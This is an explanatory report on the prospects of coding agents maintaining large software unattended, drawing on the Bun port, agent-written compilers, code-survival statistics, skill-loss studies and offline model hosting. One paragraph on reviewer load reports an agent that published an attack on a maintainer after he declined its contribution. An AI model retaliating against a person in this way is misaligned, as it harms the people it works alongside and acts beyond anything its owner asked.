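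Nobody could have read all the new code in that time. At 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, a million lines would take one person more than a year. Sumner read parts of the Rust code beside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. Before merging the port, he made sure the tests were actually running.

Unlike most maintainers, he also had an old program that showed exactly what the new one should do. Bun's tests, written in a third language, worked on both programs and made almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. With the old program and the tests to follow, the agents never had to decide how Bun should behave.

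By July users and developers had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, both languages have checks that stop the program if a condition is false. In Bun's Zig code, whatever was inside such a check always ran, but Rust removes this type of check from the version that users receive. One check contained a command the program needed, so a feature that reloads web pages during development worked in the developers' test builds but broke for users.

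### Looking after Bun since the port

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. The programmer Willison (2026) found the new version number in his copy. When the database company Prisma ran the same test on both versions, memory use grew under the old one until the system killed the program, but leveled off at about 118 megabytes under the new one.

Bun (2026) released the port to everyone as version 1.4 on 20 August. Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues, according to Bun's release notes. The next day, Bun published version 1.4.2 to fix two regressions introduced in 1.4.1. One was a memory leak. The other stopped some packaged programs from loading and could make others calculate wrong values without reporting an error.

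People still look after the code. A fuzzer runs around the clock and passes crashes to Claude, which writes fixes for humans to review. By July this had led to about 15 pull requests. The release notes for 1.4.2 credit two people and an account called robobun. They don't identify who wrote the changes that caused the two regressions, so the regressions aren't evidence against agents in particular. They do show how soon after a release a heavily used program needs someone to maintain it.

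### The C compiler and a five-month project at OpenAI

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks.

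Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort building the harness, tests and feedback that let the agents share one codebase without him. He could also compare their results with those of GCC, an established compiler, so here too the agents had a reference for correct behavior.

The agents did not finish the compiler. The blogger sahilds1 (2026) notes in *Link* that it has limitations Carlini could not fix, including a missing part for 16-bit code. Carlini wrote that new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked, as in the benchmarks with long series of changes. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison summarizes Lattner's view that design and stewardship matter more when agents write the code. The compiler was a demonstration, and these accounts date from the month it appeared,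 so they contain no evidence about upkeep.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a much longer project. Starting in late August 2025, a team built an internal product in which agents wrote every line of code. After five months, the code had grown to about a million lines, the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Human review was optional, and agents did most of the reviewing.

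Three engineers, and later seven, still worked on the project. They chose what to build, wrote the rules and improved the tools whenever the agents got stuck. For a while they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because the agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones. The team then wrote down its principles and had agents do the cleaning regularly. OpenAI said it did not yet know how coherent the design of such a system would remain over years.

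### How long merged agent code survives

Open-source projects provide a wider view, because anyone can read the history of every line after a merge. GitClear, a company that analyzes code changes, had reported that programmers were revising or reverting more of their lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread, which raised the fear that agents' code is disposable. In January 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested this in *Will It Survive?* with methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

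A survival curve shows the share of lines that nobody has changed yet, at each age. Suppose a project merges 100 lines and its developers change 20 of them within a month of merging, so survival is 80 percent. Another 30 lines were merged too recently to be observed beyond their first month, which leaves 50. If developers change five of these in the second month, 90 percent survive that month, and the curve falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. The 30 recent lines count toward survival in the first month but not the second.

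A hazard ratio compares two such groups by dividing the rate at which developers change the agents' surviving lines by the rate for human lines of the same age. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer. If the ratio stayed at 0.83, about 74 percent (0.70^0.83) of agent lines would survive to the age that 70 percent of human lines reach.

The January study found a ratio of 0.83 when every pull request counted equally. The ratio was 0.76 for the human-supervised agents and 0.95 for Devin, the autonomous one, which was too close to 1 to distinguish its code from human code. When every line counted equally, none of the ratios differed significantly from 1.

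The choice of weights matters because pull requests vary so much in size. In the researchers' example of 100 human pull requests, one adds 10,000 lines, all of which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes those. Developers have then changed 91 percent of the human code if each line counts equally, but only 1 percent if each pull request does.

### Eighty-eight answers from the same code

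In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to find out how much such choices determine the result. The data cover 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories. Agents opened 1,470 of these pull requests and people opened 1,332. The researchers tracked each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025.

They varied nine choices, such as how to follow a line when it moves, whether a change in spacing counts, and how long to watch. For the survival question they ran 88 combinations, 22 for each of the two agent groups in each of two comparisons. One comparison pools all projects, and the other compares agent code only with human code in the same project.

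The method of calculating uncertainty had the largest effect. If a developer reformats a project, thousands of its lines change at once. Treating these changes as separate events makes the error margins about 50 times too narrow. The more careful method treats lines from one project as related.

| Agents and comparison | Lines from one project related: longer / no difference / sooner | Every line independent: longer / no difference / sooner |
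|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised, all projects | 13 / 9 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Human-supervised, same project | 11 / 10 / 1 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Devin, all projects | 1 / 18 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 15 |
| Devin, same project | 0 / 22 / 0 | 11 / 4 / 7 |

"Longer" means that agent code went unchanged for longer than human code. For human-supervised agents, the direction of the result is stable, and with the careful method their code still lasts longer more often than chance would produce. Most of this result comes from Copilot, whose lines developers were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects.

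The result for Devin depends on the method. Across all projects, the hazard ratio is 0.90 if every line counts equally and 1.19 if every pull request does. One pull request contains 41.7 percent of Devin's lines, and developers changed hardly any of them. Without it, the line-weighted ratio rises to 1.42. The comparison within projects covers only 31 repositories, too few to detect a difference unless developers changed Devin's code at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate of human code.

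Other teams' conflicting results changed in the same way. Xia and Miller had found that developers changed agent and human code at similar rates but fixed defects in agent code more often. On the new data, their method gave a hazard ratio for such fixes of 0.68 when keyword rules labelled the changes and 1.37 when language models did, and neither result was statistically significant. After correcting for the models' labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four later changes fixed a defect in both agent and human code.

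Agents' merged code therefore seems unlikely to be disposable. But how long it lasts is weak evidence of its quality, because developers may leave a line alone if it is correct, if nobody uses it, or if nobody wants to touch it. Developers had also reviewed or at least accepted this code before merging it, and were still there to change it.

### Who makes the later changes

People made 1,816 of the 2,070 commits (87.7 percent) that changed agents' code after it was merged. For human code, the share was 96.9 percent. The next table shows the share of changes that agents made, counted in several ways.

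| What counts, and for how long | Human-supervised agents' code | Devin's code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, first 7 days | 14.5% | 24.6% | 2.1% |
| Commits, first 30 days | 12.3% | 22.5% | 2.3% |
| Commits, whole period | 11.4% | 14.3% | 3.1% |
| Follow-up pull requests, first 30 days | 13.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% |

Devin's share is highest at the beginning because it returns to its own code after a median of only 2.8 days. In a sample of 20 such returns, 14 continued the original job or a series of similar jobs. Copilot returned after a median of 42 days. In a sample of 20 of its returns, 14 were later maintenance, though 12 of the 20 came from a single Microsoft project.

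Two other studies seem to disagree about who maintains agents' code, but they counted different things. Sawada and colleagues counted every later commit to files that agents had created, over six months, and found that humans did about 83 percent of the maintenance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests, counting only pull requests that edited the same file within 30 days and that a check had confirmed as fixes. They found that the same agent made 69.6 percent of these fixes.

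Both can be right. Suppose developers and agents make 100 later changes to a piece of agent code, ten of them quick fixes. If agents make seven of the quick fixes and five of the other 90 changes, they have made 70 percent of the quick fixes but 12 percent of all the changes. The new data could not confirm this explanation because they do not identify verified fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied the Sawada team's method to their own data, the human share was 88.2 percent.

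Takerngsaksiri's team also found that agents' pull requests were more likely than human ones to need a quick fix, with an odds ratio of 1.62. If 10 percent of human pull requests needed one, about 15 percent of the agents' would.

The human share may be too high, because a commit under a person's name can contain code that an AI tool wrote. The share falls to 83.7 percent if commits that name an agent as co-author also count as the agent's, and not everyone records such help. All the pull requests also date from before August 2025, and agents have become much better since. But the figure also understates human involvement, because Copilot usually works on problems that developers assign to it. A commit from its account often means that a person noticed the fault and asked for the repair. For unattended maintenance, the share of changes that no person started would matter more, and none of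 these studies measured it.

### The load on reviewers

Agents have made code easier to produce, but there are not many more people to check it. Lucy Liu, an open-source developer, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that AI tools were inundating maintainers like her with contributions. "The bottleneck is now review", she said. Some changes are several thousand lines long. Aaron Powell of Microsoft said he reads AI-written code more critically than code he knows a person wrote.

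Others hand part of the review to agents too. Michael Neale, an engineer at the payments company Block, has Copilot review changes over several rounds, and says this helps finish a job when no other human is around to approve it. GitHub's Repo Assist tool sorts through a project's backlog and recommends what to do.

If two models tend to make the same mistakes, having one review the other's work is a weaker check than having a second person review it. Rahman and colleagues saw signs of this when three language models labelled the reasons for code changes. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with a person, and when all three agreed, the human label differed 14 percent of the time. Labelling changes is easier than finding bugs, and the human labels were not always right, so this only hints at how much reviewing agents would miss together.

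Agents can also cause a project trouble unrelated to code. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on the maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he declined its contribution. Its anonymous owner reportedly said that nobody had told it to, and shut it down at Shambaugh's request. If the city's agent quarrelled with the volunteers who maintain the video library, nobody at the city would know why the volunteers' fixes had stopped coming.

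### A year without engineers

There is no known public case of agents maintaining a large system, in daily use, for a year without engineers. The lack of a case is weak evidence that it can't be done. Agents that can port a program the size of Bun have existed for only a few months, so nobody has had time for a year-long trial. There may also be unreported attempts, such as a company's failure or a security ministry's success.

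An owner could find out without risking the real system. The city could run a second copy of its camera software on the same video and leave that copy to the agent, while its engineers kept maintaining the original. Both copies would face the same expired certificates, security holes and requests from the police. The engineers would have to leave the agent's copy alone even when it broke, and record the day they would have had to step in.

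## Losing the knowledge of why the code is as it is

The engineers in such a trial could step in because they know the camera software. They remember which camera model drops its connection in the cold and what the court agreed to on the phone two years ago. If the city let them go, it would keep only the part of that knowledge that is in the code and the records.

### The theory in the programmers' heads

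The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about a program would leave with its programmers. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that a programmer's main product is her own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

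According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program knows more than its documents contain. She can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why each piece is as it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see which existing feature it resembles and build on that. He thought this sense of similarity, like the ability to recognize a face or a tune, was impossible to write down as rules.

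In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can make it sensibly. To revive the program, a new team must rebuild the theory. Naur called doing this from the documents alone "strictly impossible" and thought it would be costly even with some help from the old team. He advised new teams to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more.

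### Programs whose makers left

Naur based this on two cases that he knew firsthand or from people involved. In one, a group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. Even so, several of its main proposals did not use features that the documents described at length, and would have added patches that spoiled the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

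The other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finders, who had worked on it since its design, relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further document that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

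In both cases, good documents were not enough for capable people, but neither case shows that a program becomes impossible to maintain. Programmers without the theory kept changing the compiler for years, though they made it worse. The repair of Voyager 1 from decades-old documents is also evidence that maintenance can remain possible, but that mission always had a team, so some of the theory may have passed from one generation of engineers to the next.

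Other legacy systems have a simpler problem, which is that too few people know the language they are written in. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's decades-old computers, the governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Coding agents largely solve this problem because they can read old languages, but they still need to find out what the program is for and why it works the way it does.

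### What an agent has instead of memory

A language model was trained on a great deal of public code but has no information about this particular city. Unless its harness saves something, each session starts without any memory of the earlier ones. Before every change, the agent therefore has to try to work out why the code is as it is from whatever records it can find.

| Record | What it keeps | What it often lacks |
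|---|---|---|
| Code | Exactly what the program does | Why it does that, and what the engineers tried first |
| Commit history | Who changed which line, when, and together with what | The reason, if the message only says "fix dates" |
| Tests | Behavior that somebody thought worth checking | Faults that are hard to reproduce |
| Issue records | Users' complaints and some of the discussion | Decisions that people made by phone |
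| Instruction files | Commands, conventions and warnings for agents | Anything the writer found obvious, and later changes |
| The agent's own notes | What it noticed in earlier sessions | Whatever it overlooked or misunderstood |

Some of these records include the reasons behind the code, but they rarely include rejected options, because an engineer who drops an idea before committing it leaves no trace of it in the code. Agreements with outsiders are even easier to lose because the other party has never seen the repository.

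Suppose the program that deletes the city's footage after thirty days contains this line:

`if clip.start.year < 2010: continue`

One line in a city's video program makes it skip any clip dated before 2010. The city bought its first camera in 2021, so the line looks pointless. An agent tidying the file searches the archive, finds no clip that old and removes the line, and every test passes.

The engineers added the line after a power cut in 2023. For a few minutes after restarting, the older cameras date their footage 1 January 1970. That night the deletion program treated these clips as 53 years old and deleted them, including the only footage of a stabbing. The engineers planned to have the recorder correct the dates automatically, but the court office said it would not accept footage whose date a program had altered. The engineers and the office agreed by phone that a clerk would correct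 each date by hand and sign for it. The line protects the clips until the clerk does this. They have normal dates by noon, which is why the agent found no old ones.

The commit message is "skip bad dates". The tests use simulated cameras whose clocks are always right. The issue record mentions footage lost after a power cut but not the court. An agent that read all this would probably guess the purpose of the line and keep it. But it might also see a neater solution, filling in the right time automatically. The engineers had rejected that solution, but it would also pass every test. If the agent adopted it, the city would discover the problem when a judge refused a piece of evidence.

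A test with a clip dated 1970 would have protected the line, and a short comment about the court would have ruled out the neater solution.

Human developers also remove code without knowing why it is there. In 2006 a developer at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a checking tool complained about them. He had asked about them on an OpenSSL mailing list, and nobody warned him. One of the lines supplied nearly all the randomness that went into secret keys. The keys still looked random and everything kept working, so nobody noticed until 2008 that there were now few enough possible keys for an attacker to try them all.

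### Whether written guidance helps agents

The obvious remedy is to write the missing knowledge where agents will read it. Many projects now have an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. The lesser-known projects averaged over 3,000 files. Four agents attempted the tasks without an instruction file, with a model-generated one and, where one existed, with the developers' own.

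The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the popular projects and 2 percent on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance. The generated files also made the agents 20 to 23 percent more expensive to run, because the agents read more code and ran more tests.

The agents did follow the files. They used the packaging tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the code, but this did not help the agents find the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting those written by people to requirements that the project's documents don't already contain.

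Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them, three times under each condition. In one condition the agent could consult a folder of documentation, which for two of the projects was an automatically generated wiki, 10 and 18 times as long as the instruction file.

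| What the agent had | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the code | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The instruction file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documentation to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The test was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point difference about four times in ten. Khatri's inspection of four tasks that agents had narrowly failed is more informative. He concluded that in each task the agent had designed or connected something badly, and that an extra fact about the project would not have led it to succeed. One instruction file did change how an agent worked. With a warning in the file that the full set of tests took over twenty minutes, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

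These results provide little evidence about knowledge like the reason for the 2010 rule. Both studies used tests to decide whether an agent had succeeded, so an agent that removed a guard against an untested fault would still have passed. Gloaguen and colleagues also deleted the 138 tasks' commit history, where agents might have looked for reasons. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent could not work out. Spotify's migration suggests it would, since the agent needed a list of which old data fields matched which new ones. Neither study tested notes that an agent collects over months, and a city without engineers would depend on such notes.

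### What people lose when AI writes the code

Engineers can lose the theory even if they stay on the team. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system "cognitive debt". The team's members must together understand enough of the system to change it safely, though no one person needs to understand all of it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the effect on individuals. They had 52 developers, mostly junior, write two small programs with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A random half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 developers then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group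 finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve participants who left the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40 percent, while twelve who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code averaged at least 65 percent. Participants chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have scored higher anyway.

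In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe, using either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and with better results, but understood their own code much less. When they later added features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, and worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting code. Students who approved the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user. Review alone may therefore not keep an owner's engineers familiar with the code.

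*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, that found the opposite effect on learning. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Unattended maintenance resembles having the assistant write the text, because the agent does the work and nobody needs an explanation.

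### Taking over after an agent fails

An owner might plan to call an engineer in an emergency. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) gives the closest evidence on how well she would do. Its 35 participants, from students to professional developers, each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. They were then asked to find, without AI, four or five errors planted in each method.

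| Code | Errors found | Typical time per error found | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

People took 2.7 times as long per error in unfamiliar code as in their own, and about one in eight of the places they marked as wrong was correct. The city's engineer would be in the same position as the participants in the last row, but her task would be much harder. The participants had a single method to check and a description of what it should do, and they knew it contained errors. If the camera software were as long as the factory-monitoring system, reading it at 400 lines an hour would take her about three months of full-time work.

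She could ask another model to explain the code, which the experiment did not allow. That would save a lot of time, but the model would have the same incomplete records as the agent that failed.

An engineer's experience of working with agents would not show whether she was ready to maintain the code without them. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten experienced developers using Copilot, one developer produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away operators' practice and then leaves them the cases it cannot handle. A software owner could keep engineers in practice by having them make some repairs by hand, but it would then still have technical staff.

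Some programs never had anyone who could take over their maintenance. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a healthcare platform in daily use. An operator without formal training in software engineering built it with a coding agent, and she could not have written it alone.

### What agents may do better

Computers now recognize faces without anyone having written rules for it, which weakens part of Naur's argument. He thought that only people could hold a program's theory, because it depends on similarities that nobody can express as rules, and faces were his example. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that a model's internal state during a task contains information about the program it is editing, including versions it has not written yet. An agent may therefore build something like a theory while it works, but it loses most of this when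 the session ends. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that agents can struggle to understand code.

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, in reply to Naur, that an agent's theory of a program has to be kept outside its mind, mainly in the code, where a machine can run and check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written ordinary language can express a theory too. The city would need both, because a test with a clip dated 1970 lets a machine check one reason for the code, but the agreement with the court has to be written in ordinary language.

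Agents have advantages in keeping records of why code is as it is. An agent can read ten years of commits and complaints before changing a line, which few engineers would do. It can also write down the reason for every change and the options it rejected. Engineers often skip this because it takes time and mainly helps somebody else. After a few years, the software might have better records than a human team would have left.

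A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any line of code, and a later agent may mistake that guess for a fact. Outdated advice from a wiki already contributed to one of Amazon's incidents. The agent should therefore mark its guesses and say where each fact came from. The city's engineers could also spend their last weeks answering the agent's questions about every line it could not explain. They would probably mention the phone call with the court if the agent asked about the 2010 rule.

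Agents have also made Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow, as the Bun port suggests. But Bun's agents translated the old code piece by piece, so they kept most of its odd lines. If the city's agent wrote a new deletion program from a description, the program would lack the 2010 rule unless the description mentioned it. The programmer Joel Spolsky objected to rewrites on similar grounds in 2000, arguing that the strange parts of old code are often bug fixes. The city could catch the omission by running the old and new programs side by side and comparing what they delete, but it would have to keep doing so until the next power cut.

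## Running the maintenance agent on a closed network

When a coding agent uses a commercial model, its harness sends the model's provider, at every step, the code, logs and notes it has collected. For the city, this would include source code that an attacker could examine for security holes, and logs of whom the police have searched for.

Armed forces, police and some firms may not accept this. Many classified systems also run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, so an agent there couldn't reach an outside model. Even if an owner has a connection and few secrets, the supplier may end its access. A city that had let its engineers go would then have nobody to maintain its cameras.

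### Suppliers that end access

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported countries such as China from using its models. It had already barred customers inside those countries, but some kept using the models through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Its main reason was that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule covers any company with a majority owner from such a country, including its operations abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). A firm could therefore lose access because of who owned it, regardless of how it used the model.

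The other case is Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

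When the cut-off date came, OpenAI extended the access without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that on 2 December the two companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models. Cursor also offered other companies' models, so its users could have switched if OpenAI had ended access.

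These cases are weak evidence that a city would lose its agent, since one involved a class of foreign-owned firms and the other involved a dispute between two companies. But they show that access can depend on things the user doesn't control. Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare, which might be enough to change models but not to hire and train a team of engineers.

A supplier can't switch off an open-weight model that a software owner already runs on its own machines, though it can refuse to provide the next model.

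### What the city would have to bring inside

A local agent needs most of what a connected agent gets from the internet.

- **The model.** The owner needs its weights, the file of numbers (parameters) that the model learned in training, and a serving program that loads them and answers the harness's requests.
- **Accelerators.** These are processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the model's arithmetic. They need enough fast memory to hold the weights.
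- **A harness that works offline.** OpenHands and OpenCode are open source, and an owner can connect them to a local model.
- **A package mirror.** This is a local copy of the libraries, operating-system updates and build tools the city uses, with everything those depend on. It also protects the city if a developer deletes a library from the public registry, as happened with left-pad. However, the agent can install only what somebody has copied.
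- **Documentation.** The agent needs manuals, release notes and migration guides for the versions in the mirror.
- **Test machines.** The agent needs somewhere to build the program and try out changes, with a few real cameras of each model, because the city's simulated cameras never have the wrong time.

The city also needs a way to bring in updates. Typically, a person downloads them on a connected machine, checks the digital signatures, scans the files for malware and carries them across on a disk. Some organisations instead use a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Neither method guarantees that what enters is safe. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, could spread on USB sticks.

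If the disk arrives once a week and security fixes come out at random times, about four in seven fixes will wait more than three days, the deadline US agencies had for fixing the OpenSSH hole. The delay matters less on a closed network, since an attacker has to get inside first.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

Mistral Large 4 is a good current example. The French AI company Mistral released the model's weights on 29 October 2026, and anyone can download and modify them. According to Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, the licence requires an agreement with the company only from those who resell access to the model as a service.

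The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It uses only about 52 billion of them for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. But it can choose a different set for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. The memory for the weights alone is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The model takes up 1,050 GB at 8 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it would take up 525 GB, but Mistral's 4-bit version is about 610 GB because Mistral keeps some parts of the model at 8 bits and the 4-bit format stores extra scaling factors. The sizes below come mostly from Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

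| Version | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's main release, 8 bits | 1,060 GB | One server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or two with eight older H200s each |
| Mistral's compressed release, mostly 4 bits | 610 GB | Four B200 or B300 GPUs |
| Other developers' versions, about 2 bits | 298 to 381 GB | One desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
| Smallest version, about 1 bit | 233 GB | The same |

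The GPUs must also hold working memory, which grows with the amount of text the agent has read and the number of agents running at once. A server with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB, so the 8-bit version would leave only 68 GB free, which is why vLLM, a widely used serving program, spreads it over two such servers. Four B200s have 720 GB, which leaves 110 GB beside the 4-bit version. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, says four B200s are enough, while the vLLM guide that Digital Matters cites describes a test on a full server of eight.

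Compression can also make a model worse. Mistral reports that the 4-bit version loses no accuracy on the tests it lists. For the previous model, however, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* warns of a drop in performance on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens, and recommends the 8-bit weights for them. At ten tokens a line, that is about 6,400 lines of code, which a maintenance agent could easily read in one session. Lautier knows of no public measurement of how much performance the 1-bit and 2-bit versions lose.

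A compressed version runs on a single Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). At that speed, the machine could write about 470 million tokens a year, or over two million for each of the city's 200 changes. During an outage, however, an incident agent with two minutes per turn, as in the SRE-Marathon test, could write only 1,800 tokens per turn, hardly enough to reason about one alert.

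### What it costs

Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-GPU server would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second around the clock to be as cheap as Mistral's online service, which charges $2.10 per million output tokens. That implies a rent of about $129 an hour, or $1.1 million a year.

An owner with secrets to protect would buy the machines instead. An eight-GPU server of this generation costs very roughly half a million dollars, so the city would pay about a million for two, one of them a spare. A B200 server draws up to 14 kilowatts, or about 125,000 kilowatt-hours a year at full load. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds around $19,000 a year, plus cooling.

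Mistral's online service would do the same work for far less money. Even if every change used 20 million tokens and Mistral charged all of them at the output price, 200 changes would cost $8,400 a year. So almost everything the city spent on its own servers would pay for secrecy and independence. A ministry with hundreds of systems could cut the cost per system by sharing the servers among them.

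### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average across a broad set of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. Both estimates describe general ability and are about a year old.

On maintenance tasks, the gap between closed and open-weight models varies greatly with the test. The table compares a leading closed model with the strongest open-weight model in the same study. The SREGym row combines the results for all 90 problems, with both models run in the same harness.

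| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench: all tests pass, old and new | GPT-5.5: 14.8% | Kimi K2.6: 10.7% |
| SlopCodeBench: all new tests pass | GPT-5.5: 28.1% | Kimi K2.6: 18.9% |
| SWE-Chain: share of new tests passed | Claude Opus 4.7: 60.8% | GLM-5.1: 38.1% |
| SWE-Chain: precision | Claude Opus 4.7: 80.6% | GLM-5.1: 49.9% |
| SREGym: outage explained and fixed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: about 55% | Kimi K2.5: about 27% |

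The gap looks smallest in the first row, where Orlanski and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 passed 21 of 196 checkpoints, GPT-5.5 passed 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 16. But no model did well under that rule, which left little room for a gap. The SWE-Chain and SREGym results are more worrying for the city because they cover damage to working features and the repair of live systems. Chen and colleagues named the open-weight GLM-5 as a strong performer on eight-month project histories, though it broke a working test in at least half of them.

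Mistral Large 4 is newer than these open-weight models and may have closed part of the gap, though most of the evidence comes from Mistral. In a blind comparison by the data company Surge, graders preferred Mistral Large 4's code to that of three other open-weight models, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Mistral's in 78 percent of cases. Mistral Large 4 scored 19.7 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. That was the highest score among the six models Mistral compared, which included no leading closed models.

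Mistral's charts also show that the best model for one part of maintenance may not be the best for another. Mistral Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents that work through typed commands, and GLM-5.3 scored 40. On Artificial Analysis's index of finding, reproducing and patching security holes, Mistral Large 4 scored 51 percent, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56, although Mistral claims the lead in defensive security. On a closed network, the city could run one model for security patches and another for the rest if it had enough memory for both.

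### Working without online documentation

No public test seems to compare agents on the same maintenance tasks with and without internet access. The closest evidence comes from DepBench, where the agents could read documentation online. One of them solved 15 more of the dependency updates when its instructions told it, among other things, to read the migration guide for the exact version. An agent on a closed network couldn't follow that instruction unless somebody had copied the guide onto the network.

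The missing documents matter most when the software is newer than the model. A model's training data ends at some date, so the model has no information about later releases unless someone provides it. When the city buys a new type of camera in 2029, the agent will need the manufacturer's manual. It could send a request for the manual, provided someone outside the network reads its requests.

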